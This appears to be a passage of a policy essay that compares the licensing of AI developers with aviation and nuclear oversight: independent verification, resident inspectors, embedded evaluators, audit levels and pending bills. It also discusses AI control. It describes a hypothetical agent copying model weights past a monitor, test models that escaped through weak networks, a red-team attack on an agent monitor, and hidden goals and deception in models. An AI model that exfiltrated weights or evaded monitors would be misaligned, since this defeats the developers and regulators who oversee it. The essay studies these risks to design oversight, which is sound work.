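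Anthropic replied that Cathedral had spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to outside products. By Anthropic's account, the agents reached some business contacts and basic account records, but no model weights, system code or customer conversations. Its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off access the same day. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications, breaking the rules of its bug bounty program (which pays outsiders to find flaws) and not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral said that it had followed good research practice and minimized its access to data.

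Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, read the draft at the newspaper's invitation. He thought the researchers had found significant problems and that Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better, although every company struggles with this risk.

If Anthropic's account is right, the barrier between its business systems and its weights held, much as a fire suppression system might have contained SabreTech's mistake. A rule limited to products bought for safety purposes would not have covered this software. An AI version of Criterion VII should cover any product that can reach sensitive systems, whatever the company bought it for. Chats about unreleased models should count as sensitive, because they could help a thief find the weights.

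### Whether a second copy counts as a second person

Criterion III requires a nuclear plant to have its designs verified by people "other than those who performed the original design", though the verifiers may work for the same company. They can review the design, repeat the calculation by a different method, or test a prototype under the worst conditions the design allows for. Similarly, nobody at an airline may perform a required inspection of their own maintenance work. Only the inspectors' supervisors, or a manager over both inspection and maintenance, can overrule an inspector.

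AI now writes most of the code at the leading developers, including code for training and monitoring other AI. When a copy of Wexcombe's model W-1 writes a change, another copy can review it within minutes. Both copies have the same weights, so the review is like an engineer checking their own work without remembering having done it. Reviewing the work afresh does help. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models let more bad code and risky actions through when the work appeared as their own earlier output than when the same work arrived in a new conversation.

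But a fresh copy mostly catches slips. If W-1 misunderstands how a security setting works, the reviewing copy probably misunderstands it too. A hidden goal acquired in training would be worse still, since every copy would have it.

A different company's model is not a fully independent check on AI work, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve, and that models acting as judges favor models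 similar to themselves. These studies mostly used test questions rather than code reviews, so they don't show how many bugs a second model would miss.

Overlap between reviewers' mistakes could still have a large effect. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20 of 100 flaws. If their mistakes are independent, about four flaws get past both. If the second reviewer misses half of what the first one missed, ten get past both.

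Human review also has problems. In March 2026, when Anthropic launched an automated code reviewer, it reported that code output per engineer had tripled in a year and that many changes got only a quick skim. After Anthropic began using the tool on its own code, the share of changes that received substantive comments rose from 16 percent to 54 percent. Anthropic left the final approval to a person. In a 2026 survey by Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, 96 percent of developers said they did not fully trust AI-written code, but only 48 percent said they always checked it before adding it to the project. An engineer who approves thousands of lines after a skim is in much the same position as the SabreTech mechanic who signed for the work of 72 people.

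AI reviewers may already find more flaws than human ones, but requiring a human reviewer could still be worthwhile, because a person may catch more of what W-1 missed than another copy of W-1 would. Wexcombe could measure this by planting 200 flaws in its code. If W-1 and the human reviewers each missed 40, and their mistakes were independent, about eight flaws would get past both. If 20 did, the second check would be much less useful than it seemed.

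Criterion III therefore applies to AI developers' safeguards, such as access controls, agent monitors and shutdown switches, as long as a person verifies them. The engineer who asked W-1 for the code should count as one of its designers, so someone else must approve it, and an inspector could check the records to confirm that the two names differ. An AI reviewer should replace that person only once there is a shared way to measure whether its mistakes differ from W-1's. Until then, Wexcombe could use another of Criterion III's methods and test the code with conventional software, working from a specification that a person has checked. W-1's misunderstandings wouldn't affect these tests, though the tests can't catch an error in the specification.

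## Inspection after licensing, and losing the license

Records of who wrote and who approved a change are useful only if someone outside the company reads them. The FAA and the NRC keep inspecting a company for as long as it holds its permission to operate, and both can revoke that permission.

### The FAA's assigned inspectors

The FAA assigns an office to each large airline. Three principal inspectors lead the oversight, one each for flight operations, maintenance and avionics (an airplane's electronics). In 2013, the Department of Transportation's inspector general reported that this branch of the FAA had about 4,000 safety inspectors, but they also oversee charter companies, repair stations, flight schools and individual pilots.

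The inspectors plan their work with the Safety Assurance System, an FAA tool separate from the SMS that an airline runs. It breaks an airline into small parts, such as de-icing or the storage of spares, and supplies questions about whether the airline designed its procedures for each part well and whether staff follow them. The office uses the answers to update its view of the risks and sends inspectors where the risks look greatest. An airline that is merging, growing fast or short of money can expect more visits. At Larkfield Air, the fictional airline with the snowy mountain route, an inspector could ride in the cockpit and see whether captains really abandon bad approaches.

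Inspectors who work with one company for years can grow too close to it. In 2007 Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had missed required checks for cracks on 46 of its 737s, which had made almost 60,000 flights while the checks were overdue. An FAA supervisor let the airplanes stay in service while Southwest caught up, and they made over 1,000 more flights. Two FAA inspectors objected and eventually testified to Congress. Southwest paid $7.5 million to settle the case.

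### Resident inspectors and colored findings

The NRC stations at least two resident inspectors at every operating nuclear plant. They have offices on site, attend the plant's meetings and can enter most areas without notice. The agency reassigns them after at most seven years, partly to prevent the closeness between inspectors and the company that caused trouble at Southwest. Covering more than 50 sites takes over 100 resident inspectors. Specialists from regional offices also visit.

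Since 2000, the NRC has used the Reactor Oversight Process to decide how closely to watch each plant. Staff rate an inspection finding by how much the problem raised the yearly chance of core damage, when they can calculate that increase. They also rate data that the plant reports, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns.

| Color | Added yearly chance of core damage | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
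| Green | Less than 1 in 1 million | Routine inspection, and the plant fixes the problem itself |
| White | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | An extra inspection of the cause and the repair |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | A broader inspection that looks for related failures |
| Red | More than 1 in 10,000 | A large team examines the whole plant, including its safety culture |

Several white findings in the same area can also trigger the same response as a yellow one. If the NRC loses confidence that a plant can run safely, it orders the plant to shut down. Executive Order 14300 directed the agency to revise its reactor oversight process to reduce unnecessary burdens, so the details may change.

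A company knows in advance how the regulator will respond to each result, which makes the response harder to bargain over. An AI agency could copy this, but nobody can calculate an AI equivalent of core damage risk, so it would need a cruder scale, such as the number of safeguards that failed. Suppose an agent at Wexcombe, the fictional AI developer, tries to copy the stored weights. If the access controls stop it but the monitor misses the attempt, one safeguard has failed, and the agency sends someone to find out why. If the agent gets a copy and only a block on outgoing traffic keeps it inside the company, at least one more has failed, and the agency inspects every system that the same team maintains. The count doesn't measure probability, but two inspectors would usually agree on it.

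### INPO

Nuclear companies also inspect each other. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which has a few hundred employees. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other plants spends roughly two weeks at each plant and grades it from 1, the best, to 5. Chief executives learn the grades in front of one another, and the industry's insurer considers them when setting premiums. INPO keeps its reports confidential so that plant staff will speak freely, but this prevents the public from judging how well INPO works.

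INPO can't close a plant, and the strongest example of its influence depended on the NRC, which can. In 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down because control room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that the company's management had to change, and the two top executives soon left. The plant restarted in 1989.

Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, conclude from aviation and nuclear power that industry-led safety programs can be useful for frontier AI too. The developers already have a consortium, the Frontier Model Forum. But when INPO began, most nuclear utilities had local monopolies and could share their mistakes without losing customers, while AI developers compete for the same customers and staff. Peer inspection would carry over to AI only if there were an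 agency that could act when a company ignored its peers, and a rule on what visiting engineers may see of a rival's work.

### Suspending or revoking permission

Under section 44709 of title 49, the FAA can re-inspect an airline at any time and can modify, suspend or revoke its certificate if safety requires it. An appeal to the NTSB normally puts the order on hold, but if the FAA declares an emergency, the order takes effect at once. The airline then has 48 hours to ask the NTSB to review whether there is an emergency. The board must answer that request within five days and decide the whole appeal within 60 days. The NRC can also make an order effective immediately, and the company can ask for a hearing.

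Regulators hardly ever revoke a large operator's license. The FAA occasionally takes certificates from small charter companies, but the best-known case at a sizable passenger airline in recent decades was ValuJet, which technically stopped flying by agreement. After the 1996 crash and a month of intensive inspections, it signed an order to cease flying on June 17, and it resumed with a smaller fleet on September 30. Its passengers got refunds or found seats on other airlines. The NRC appears never to have revoked the license of an operating power reactor over its safety record. When it closed Peach Bottom, households kept their electricity because the owner bought power elsewhere, at considerable cost.

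Narrower penalties are more common. In 2024, after a series of incidents at United Airlines, the FAA held up some of the airline's new routes and aircraft for about two months. After the door plug blowout that year, it capped Boeing's 737 MAX production at 38 a month. An AI agency could similarly freeze the size of a developer's training runs until the developer fixed a problem.

### Davis-Besse

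The Davis-Besse plant near Toledo, Ohio, had a QA program, resident inspectors and green ratings. In March 2002, workers repairing cracked tubes on the lid of its reactor vessel found a hole the size of a football. Acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel, leaving a stainless steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick to hold back water at over 2,000 pounds per square inch. The lining had begun to bulge.

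The cooling water in this type of reactor contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. The water had leaked through a cracked tube for years. The NRC later estimated the chance of core damage in the year before the shutdown at about 6 in 1,000, some 60 times the threshold for a red finding.

Plant staff had seen many of the signs:

- From 1999, filters in a radiation monitor clogged with boric acid and rust. Staff had to change them every day or two instead of about once a month, and at one point they moved the monitor's intake.
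- Acid deposits coated the units that cooled the air around the reactor, so staff cleaned them again and again.
- During the refueling shutdown of 2000, staff photographed rust-colored deposits flowing from the lid. Workers ran out of time to remove them all, but the work record showed the job as done.
- Engineers had proposed cutting larger openings so that people could see and clean the lid properly. Managers kept postponing the work.

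Under Criterion XVI, the plant should have looked for a common cause, but staff treated each sign as a separate task, and leaks from nearby joints could have been a harmless explanation for all of them. An audit of the cleaning record would have found a completed form, and only someone who looked at the lid could have known that the form was wrong.

The NRC's inspector general later found that the agency's own inspectors had also received the plant's 2000 report on the deposits and had not followed it up. In August 2001, after another plant found dangerous cracks in similar tubes, the NRC asked companies with vulnerable plants to inspect theirs by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait for its next refueling at the end of March. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, then accepted a compromise date of February 16. The inspector general concluded that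 they had made that decision in large part to spare the company expense.

The plant stayed closed for two years, and repairs and replacement power cost about $600 million. The NRC fined FirstEnergy $5.45 million, its largest fine, and the company paid $28 million to settle a criminal case over misleading the agency. The closure cost about 18 times as much as the fine and settlement combined. Courts convicted a manager and an engineer of hiding information from the NRC and sentenced both to probation. The NRC let the plant restart in 2004 on condition that outside experts assess it every year for five years.

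The signs look clearer in hindsight than they did at the time, but an AI developer could easily make the same mistake. Staff who receive too many alerts about an agent may adjust the monitor until the alerts stop, much as the plant moved its monitor's intake. An inspector should ask for every alert that staff silenced in the past six months, sort the list by agent and by system, and look for a common cause. The inspector should also test some safeguards directly, because reading a record doesn't show whether it is true.

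### Evaluators inside AI companies

No law puts a government inspector inside an American AI company. The nearest equivalent is the embedded evaluator, an outsider who works in a developer's offices with access to its internal systems.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, argues for embedded evaluators in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It says outsiders used to examine a nearly finished model shortly before release, when some of the worst risks might already have arisen inside the company. Many risks also depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether monitors cover every use of it. Apollo has an interest here, since it does this kind of work.

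Anthropic began giving six people from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to an employee's in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they have company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require redactions in METR's reports but can't veto them. METR is funded mainly by donations and has said it doesn't take payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free use of their models.

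METR soon disagreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It accepted that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If the NRC disagreed like this with a company running a nuclear plant, the dispute would go through a set procedure and could lead to more inspection. METR could publish its view, and Anthropic could decide what to do about it.

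METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, which Anthropic said could help rival developers. METR had the right to disclose this and to describe what was missing, so readers know how much they are taking on trust, but they can't check the reasoning.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few people, has close social ties to AI companies, and has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic can't withdraw. The point about authority is the strongest, since a nuclear company can't dismiss the resident inspectors at its plants. METR's work still has some value as a check. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents and, METR reports, found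 several new vulnerabilities.

Anthropic also has a commercial evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of evaluation. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic will pay Accenture and says that pooled or government funding would be better.

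### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", but the agreements the company announced on November 16 give them less. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors.

Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will look for signs that models try to undermine their own safeguards during training, testing and internal use. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training that rewards a model for good results). Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) compares Goodfire's role to contract work, which seems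 fair.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest terms. For six weeks from early December, the nonprofit's staff can use a handful of models, read their raw reasoning, and review selected safety tests. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for further access, but Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment, and OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce may not publish any results about models that exist only inside the company, so the public won't learn about the stage that embedded evaluators are supposed to reveal. An OpenAI board committee will receive the complete findings and can hear disputes.

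Access to staff is limited too. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can disclose a refusal. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

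If Boeing had had to confirm each employee's answers before publication, the FAA's expert panel would have had far less to report.

### Auditors without accreditation

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the White House accord calls for outside auditors without defining who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could comply with a thorough audit and another with a shallow one. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would gain if accreditation became compulsory. But the complaint about the accord is correct, and Anthropic and OpenAI have also said that standards don't exist.

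Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a way to compare audits. Their four AI Assurance Levels state how much an audit's conclusion depends on trusting the company:

- AAL-1 matches the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mostly speaks about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the starting point for frontier AI generally.
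- AAL-2 requires more access to private information, takes less on the company's word and looks at the company as a whole. They want the leading developers to reach it soon.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 would leave progressively less to trust, until at AAL-4 the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. Neither is feasible yet.

AAL-4 would be very hard to reach, since people at Davis-Besse misled a regulator that had inspectors on site. The levels are still useful, because a reader would know that a clean AAL-1 report gives little information about the company's management.

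Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose financial ties and observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and industry. They propose an accreditation program and an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. Several contributors work at Apollo, METR or Transluce, whose business the proposals would help. Some of the rules would also constrain these contributors, which makes their advice easier to trust.

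| Arrangement | Who pays | Access | Who publishes | Who can stop the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC resident inspectors | Mostly the industry, through compulsory fees | Almost anywhere on site | The NRC | The NRC |
| METR at Anthropic | Mainly METR's donors | Similar to an employee's | METR, after Anthropic's redactions | Only Anthropic |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic, with Accenture also investing | Comparable to an employee's | No agreed standard | Only Anthropic |
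| OpenAI's four assessors | OpenAI covers computing for Transluce, which takes no fee; terms differ | Selected models, records and staff | The assessors, within OpenAI's limits | Only OpenAI |
| The accord's auditors | The company | Not defined | Not defined | Only the company, through its board |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | Usually the company now; urges alternatives | Rises with the assurance level | Auditors in full to the board, and in summary to the public | Not the auditors |

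Nuclear regulation shows that an industry can fund its inspections without compromising the inspectors. Plants pay for the NRC's work, but they can't choose the inspector, shorten the visit or stop paying. An AI agency could collect a fee from every developer and assign the auditors itself.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "auditing" is premature, because developers don't make standardized safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape control. That is right for the claim that a model is safe, but, as with quality assurance, an auditor can still check narrower promises, such as monitoring every training run. Cotra's argument also strengthens the case against heavy redaction, because other researchers can't improve a method if they never see the evidence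 behind it.

Continuing inspection would carry over to AI labs only if an agency had a legal right of entry and enough people who understand both AI development and auditing. The embedded evaluators are a useful trial and could train some of those people. Outside audits would need accreditation, a published list of what to check, and payment that the company can't withhold. Audits against a company's own commitments could begin before the rest was in place.

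### The Fable 5 episode

In the summer of 2026, the US government showed that it could stop a model without a licensing law. When Anthropic released Fable 5, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it, according to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026). The White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. The government had lifted both restrictions by the end of July, after informal negotiations. The episode supports at least part of ARI's charge that the administration blocks releases without published criteria.

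Under the FAA's emergency procedure, the agency would have had to give its reasons for the same decision, and Anthropic could have had an independent ruling on whether there was an emergency within about a week. Export controls govern what goes abroad, so they don't give a company a list of defects to fix before its product can return. Thomas calls the approach improvised and would give the power to suspend a model to a government agency that supervised a self-regulatory body for the industry.

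Fable 5 was also an easier case than a revocation would be. It was a new model, so few businesses can have depended on it for long. Revoking Wexcombe's license would withdraw every model it sells, including ones that hospitals, banks and software companies had built into their work.

If an AI lab lost its license, its customers might not find another supplier quickly, whereas an airline's passengers can usually find another flight. Suppose Wexcombe does 30 percent of the work that businesses give to AI models, and its rivals run their computers at 85 percent of capacity. The rivals could take on about 12 of those 30 points, so nearly 60 percent of Wexcombe's work would at first have no supplier. Customers who did switch would have to test their software again, because another model would behave differently.

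An agency could reduce the damage by preparing for it. Wexcombe's license could require it to keep an older, well-tested model ready to replace W-1, the way a grid operator keeps spare generators. If the problem were Wexcombe's management rather than a particular model, the agency could forbid new training runs and releases but let existing models stay in service under outside supervision. Full withdrawal would come later, on a published date that gave customers time to switch.

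Revocation also wouldn't remove the hazard. When a nuclear plant closes for good, its owner still holds a license for the spent fuel and has to guard it, using money it had to set aside in advance for decommissioning. A company that lost its AI license would still have its weights, and it might soon be unable to pay the people who protect them. The agency should therefore end the right to train and operate models but keep the security duties in force, and require developers to set aside money to guard or destroy the weights.

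Suspending a single permission in a license, such as internet access for agents, would work for AI labs too, because the developer can switch the activity off and an inspector can confirm that it did. Revoking the whole license would require spare capacity among rivals, fallback models and funds for protecting the weights. Until those exist, a large developer could reasonably expect the agency to avoid revocation, so most of the pressure would have to come from freezes on training and releases.

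## Arguments for and against licensing AI developers this way

A government could require approval for each AI model, as it does for each new drug, without regulating how the company runs itself. AI licensing proposals in Congress have differed on whether to regulate the company, the model or both.

### The argument for regulating the company

The fullest argument for regulating the company comes from Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. Dean Ball later joined the White House science office, and Ketan Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale. Their argument has four main premises:

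1. No measurable property of a model is a reliable sign of how dangerous it is, and the best available signs go out of date quickly.
2. Much of the danger arises inside the company, often before release, and some of it doesn't come from any particular model.
3. The companies at the frontier are few, and they change more slowly than their models, so lawmakers can keep track of them.
4. American law already regulates companies more than products in industries where the products change fast and their safety depends on how the company behaves every day.

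They conclude that characteristics such as spending should determine which companies the law covers, and that many of its rules should concern what those companies do.

A threshold based on training compute can miss capable models. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in September 2024, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That same month OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at math and coding and almost certainly fell below the threshold. Operations are also hard to count. A law would have to specify whether to include the computing that produced artificial training data, or a failed run that engineers restarted. A developer could also choose its methods to stay just under the limit.

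Lawmakers could instead cover any model with a dangerous ability, but then a developer could avoid the law by not looking for dangerous abilities. That is a convincing argument against using abilities to decide who the law covers, but it isn't a reason for an agency to ignore a model's abilities once the company is covered.

The incidents of 2026 support the premise that danger can arise inside the company, since the models that attacked outsiders during tests got out through badly configured networks. Ball and Ramakrishnan add cases that no rule about a single model would cover. A spy could steal a training method, or a company could quietly abolish the committee that was supposed to stop a dangerous project. Two models in the same company might also be dangerous only together, if one is a capable agent that knows nothing about biological weapons and the other is a weaker model that has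 the knowledge.

The premise that only a few companies need regulating may not hold for long. The paper counts five to ten frontier developers in the United States and suggests covering any company that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to this year. A company could split itself up to stay below that threshold, but banking and labor law already treat closely connected companies as one, and a split would be easy to spot among so few developers. A more serious problem is that dangerous abilities may spread to cheaper models. If the cost of reaching a given ability fell by two-thirds a year, matching a $1 billion model would cost about $37 million three years later. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that regulating the largest companies would then be necessary but not enough, and say they have no very good answer for the rest.

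Their comparison of banks with drug makers supports the fourth premise. A manufacturer usually can't make a pill riskier after it leaves the factory, but a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe account risky overnight. A model on Wexcombe's own servers is like the bank account, because Wexcombe's monitors and filters protect it every day. A model whose weights Wexcombe has published is more like the pill, so the comparison favors a separate approval for publishing weights.

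Even if all four premises are true, they don't establish that AI companies need a license. Ball and Ramakrishnan say their approach could support anything from disclosure rules to the intensive supervision that nuclear plants get. The argument for a license also has to assume that punishing a company after it causes harm is not enough. That is plausible for the disasters the state laws address, which could cost more than a company is worth. But a license is useful only if the company can show something worthwhile beforehand. Wexcombe can show that it controls access to its weights and notices planted incidents, but it can't show that its next model will be safe.

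### The argument for approving each model

Dario Amodei proposed an FAA-style system for AI in June 2026, although his company, Anthropic, would need the approvals. One argument for approving individual models is that developers don't fully control what training produces, so even a careful company with an excellent record can end up with a dangerous model. Approval also gives the agency a definite point to refuse a model, which matters most when the weights can't be recalled after release.

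The Boeing 737 MAX shows how product approval can fail. In 2017 the FAA approved it as a modified version of an airplane first certified in 1967, and left much of the checking to Boeing's employees. Late in development, Boeing gave a piece of flight-control software more power to push the nose down. The software contributed to two fatal crashes, and Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about it. An AI regulator would have the same trouble deciding how much a modified product has changed, and would depend on the company for most of its evidence.

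Licensing a company and approving its individual models are compatible in principle, and aviation uses both kinds of approval, but they compete for inspectors. If Wexcombe released six models a year and made 20 significant changes to them, and each review took 60 days, the agency would have about four reviews of Wexcombe open at any time. With eight such developers, it would have about 34. A company license could reduce the load by letting a trusted developer make routine changes without separate approval. The agency could then require that approval only for steps such as a larger training run, access to the open internet or the publication of weights. The 737 MAX is a warning about this arrangement too, since the agency would have to keep testing whether the developer deserved its trust.

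### A permit with few rules about the company

The bill that comes closest to licensing is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, H.R. 10538, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

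The company would also have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). According to Wilkins's *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (2026), developers would have to give the department access to their data centers and digital systems, and the department could adjust the definition of "advanced" AI. The bill would therefore require both permission for the company and approval of the product.

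The bill's permanent ban could prohibit the systems its permits are meant to allow, though. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence partly as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. A regulator could reasonably find that the best models already do this. The bill would also ban systems with "precursor characteristics", which include the ability to deceive humans, something today's models can already do.

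The summary is mostly about what models can do. Neither it nor the press accounts mention requirements for an accountable executive, quality records or independence for the staff who run tests, though the department could write them later.

Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence includes penalties of up to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered the bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, though several employees of AI companies endorsed it. Democrats take the majority in January 2027, but President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight and could veto the bill.

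### Rules about the company with no permit

The main bipartisan bill takes the opposite approach. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would license the verifiers who check AI companies instead of the companies. It sorts developers by size:

- **Frontier developers** have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or started to. They would report safety incidents and publish a report on each new model.
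- **Large frontier developers** also had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. They would follow a safety framework, hire an auditor each year to check that they had complied with it, and register with the Commerce Department.
- **Very large frontier developers** had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period. They would also hire a verifier licensed by the department to judge whether their safety measures were adequate.

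Commerce would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for the frameworks and would review them every year. This would fill the largest gap in the state laws, which let each company decide how much to promise. But registration would be a formality, as it is in New York and Illinois.

At least every six months, the verifier would send a report to Commerce and the developer at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to say how it would correct any weakness, and the verifier would then have seven days to say whether that was enough. By the thirtieth day, the developer would have to file its own account with Commerce, including the verifier's opinion. The penalties cover missing reports and refused access, but not ignoring the verifier's advice, unless Commerce's regulations make the corrections compulsory.

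Fines could reach $1 million a day for each violation. A violation lasting a year could cost $365 million, about a fifth of average yearly revenue for a company just over the "very large" threshold. That is a far stronger deterrent than the state fines.

Under the revenue tests, a laboratory that spent $3 billion on training but had nothing to sell would not count as large. It would need no framework or audit, even though it could be using a powerful model internally. Ball and Ramakrishnan's test, which considers only spending, would cover it.

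The bill would also stop states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on developers for transparency, audits, incident reporting or required approval to train a model. Congress would decline to license developers and also prevent states from doing so. Courts would probably have to decide whether "new" covers the laws that California, New York and Illinois have already passed.

Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the bill, and the House referred it to two committees on July 23, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill grew out of a wider package, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. That package is the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a June discussion draft whose first part covers frontier AI.

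### The other designs

Some proposals fall between requiring a permit and imposing duties. A 2025 U.S. Senate bill, S. 2938, would bar anyone from deploying an advanced AI system without complying with duties that include giving the government information about it, with a minimum fine of $1 million a day. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or slow a dangerous model, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). It would also require the company to build a mechanism for doing this. An inspector could test the mechanism with a timed drill.

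Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, published six principles for regulating frontier AI in October, which call for mandatory safety standards, continuous independent testing and accountability for developers (Stiffler 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*). A government could put these into effect with or without licensing developers. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, favors an agency modeled on the NRC, which would presumably require developers to get permission in advance.

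Another model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that American stockbrokers must join. FINRA writes rules, examines its members and can expel them, while the Securities and Exchange Commission approves the rules and hears appeals. Membership certifies the firm as an organization, because a new firm must show that it has enough capital, qualified managers and a workable system of supervision. Thomas, who called the government's handling of Fable 5 improvised, wants a similar body for AI.

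FINRA can hire without government pay limits and draws on people who know the industry. But the industry also has a strong influence over it, and it can act only within its remit. FINRA and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without finding his fraud, which he ran through an advisory business that they didn't supervise. An AI body that could examine only released models could likewise miss problems in unreleased ones.

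| Design | Permission in advance? | What it asks of the company | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538) | Yes, for the company and for each deployment | Plans, and access to its data centers and systems | Introduced in September |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | No, only registration | Framework, yearly audit and, for the largest, a licensed verifier | Introduced in July and sent to committee |
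| Great American AI Act | Its frontier proposals led to the FRONTIER Act | See the FRONTIER Act | Discussion draft |
| S. 2938 | No separate permit, but no deployment without compliance | Information about its systems | Introduced in 2025 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No | Incident reports and a working shutdown | Announced in July |
| Cantwell's framework | Compatible with either | Safety standards and continuous testing | Statement of principles |
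| Khanna's agency | Yes, if it follows the NRC | Would depend on the agency's rules | Proposal |
| A FINRA for AI | Yes, if it copies FINRA's membership rules | Industry rules under a government supervisor | Proposal |

Any bill that hasn't passed will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Licenses and incumbents

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, has warned that licensing tends to protect companies that already have licenses. The agency's earlier history supports him. In 1966 the FCC restricted cable systems in the 100 largest television markets from bringing in stations from other cities, which shielded the local broadcasters it had licensed. Leading AI companies' own calls for licensing also look suspicious, such as the one OpenAI's Sam Altman made before a Senate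 committee in May 2023.

Airline history suggests that economic licensing harms competition more than safety licensing does. Until Congress deregulated the industry in 1978, the Civil Aeronautics Board could refuse an airline because it thought the public didn't need another one. Between 1950 and 1974 it received 79 applications to enter scheduled service and approved none. The FAA can't refuse a safety certificate on that ground, and half of the applicants in the early 1990s went on to fly. An AI license should likewise not depend on whether the market needs another developer.

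Compliance costs take up a larger share of a small company's budget. If a license cost $20 million a year to maintain, it would take 0.2 percent of the budget of a developer spending $10 billion a year, but 20 percent for one spending $100 million. Requiring licenses only for companies that spend more than $1 billion a year would keep that share below 2 percent.

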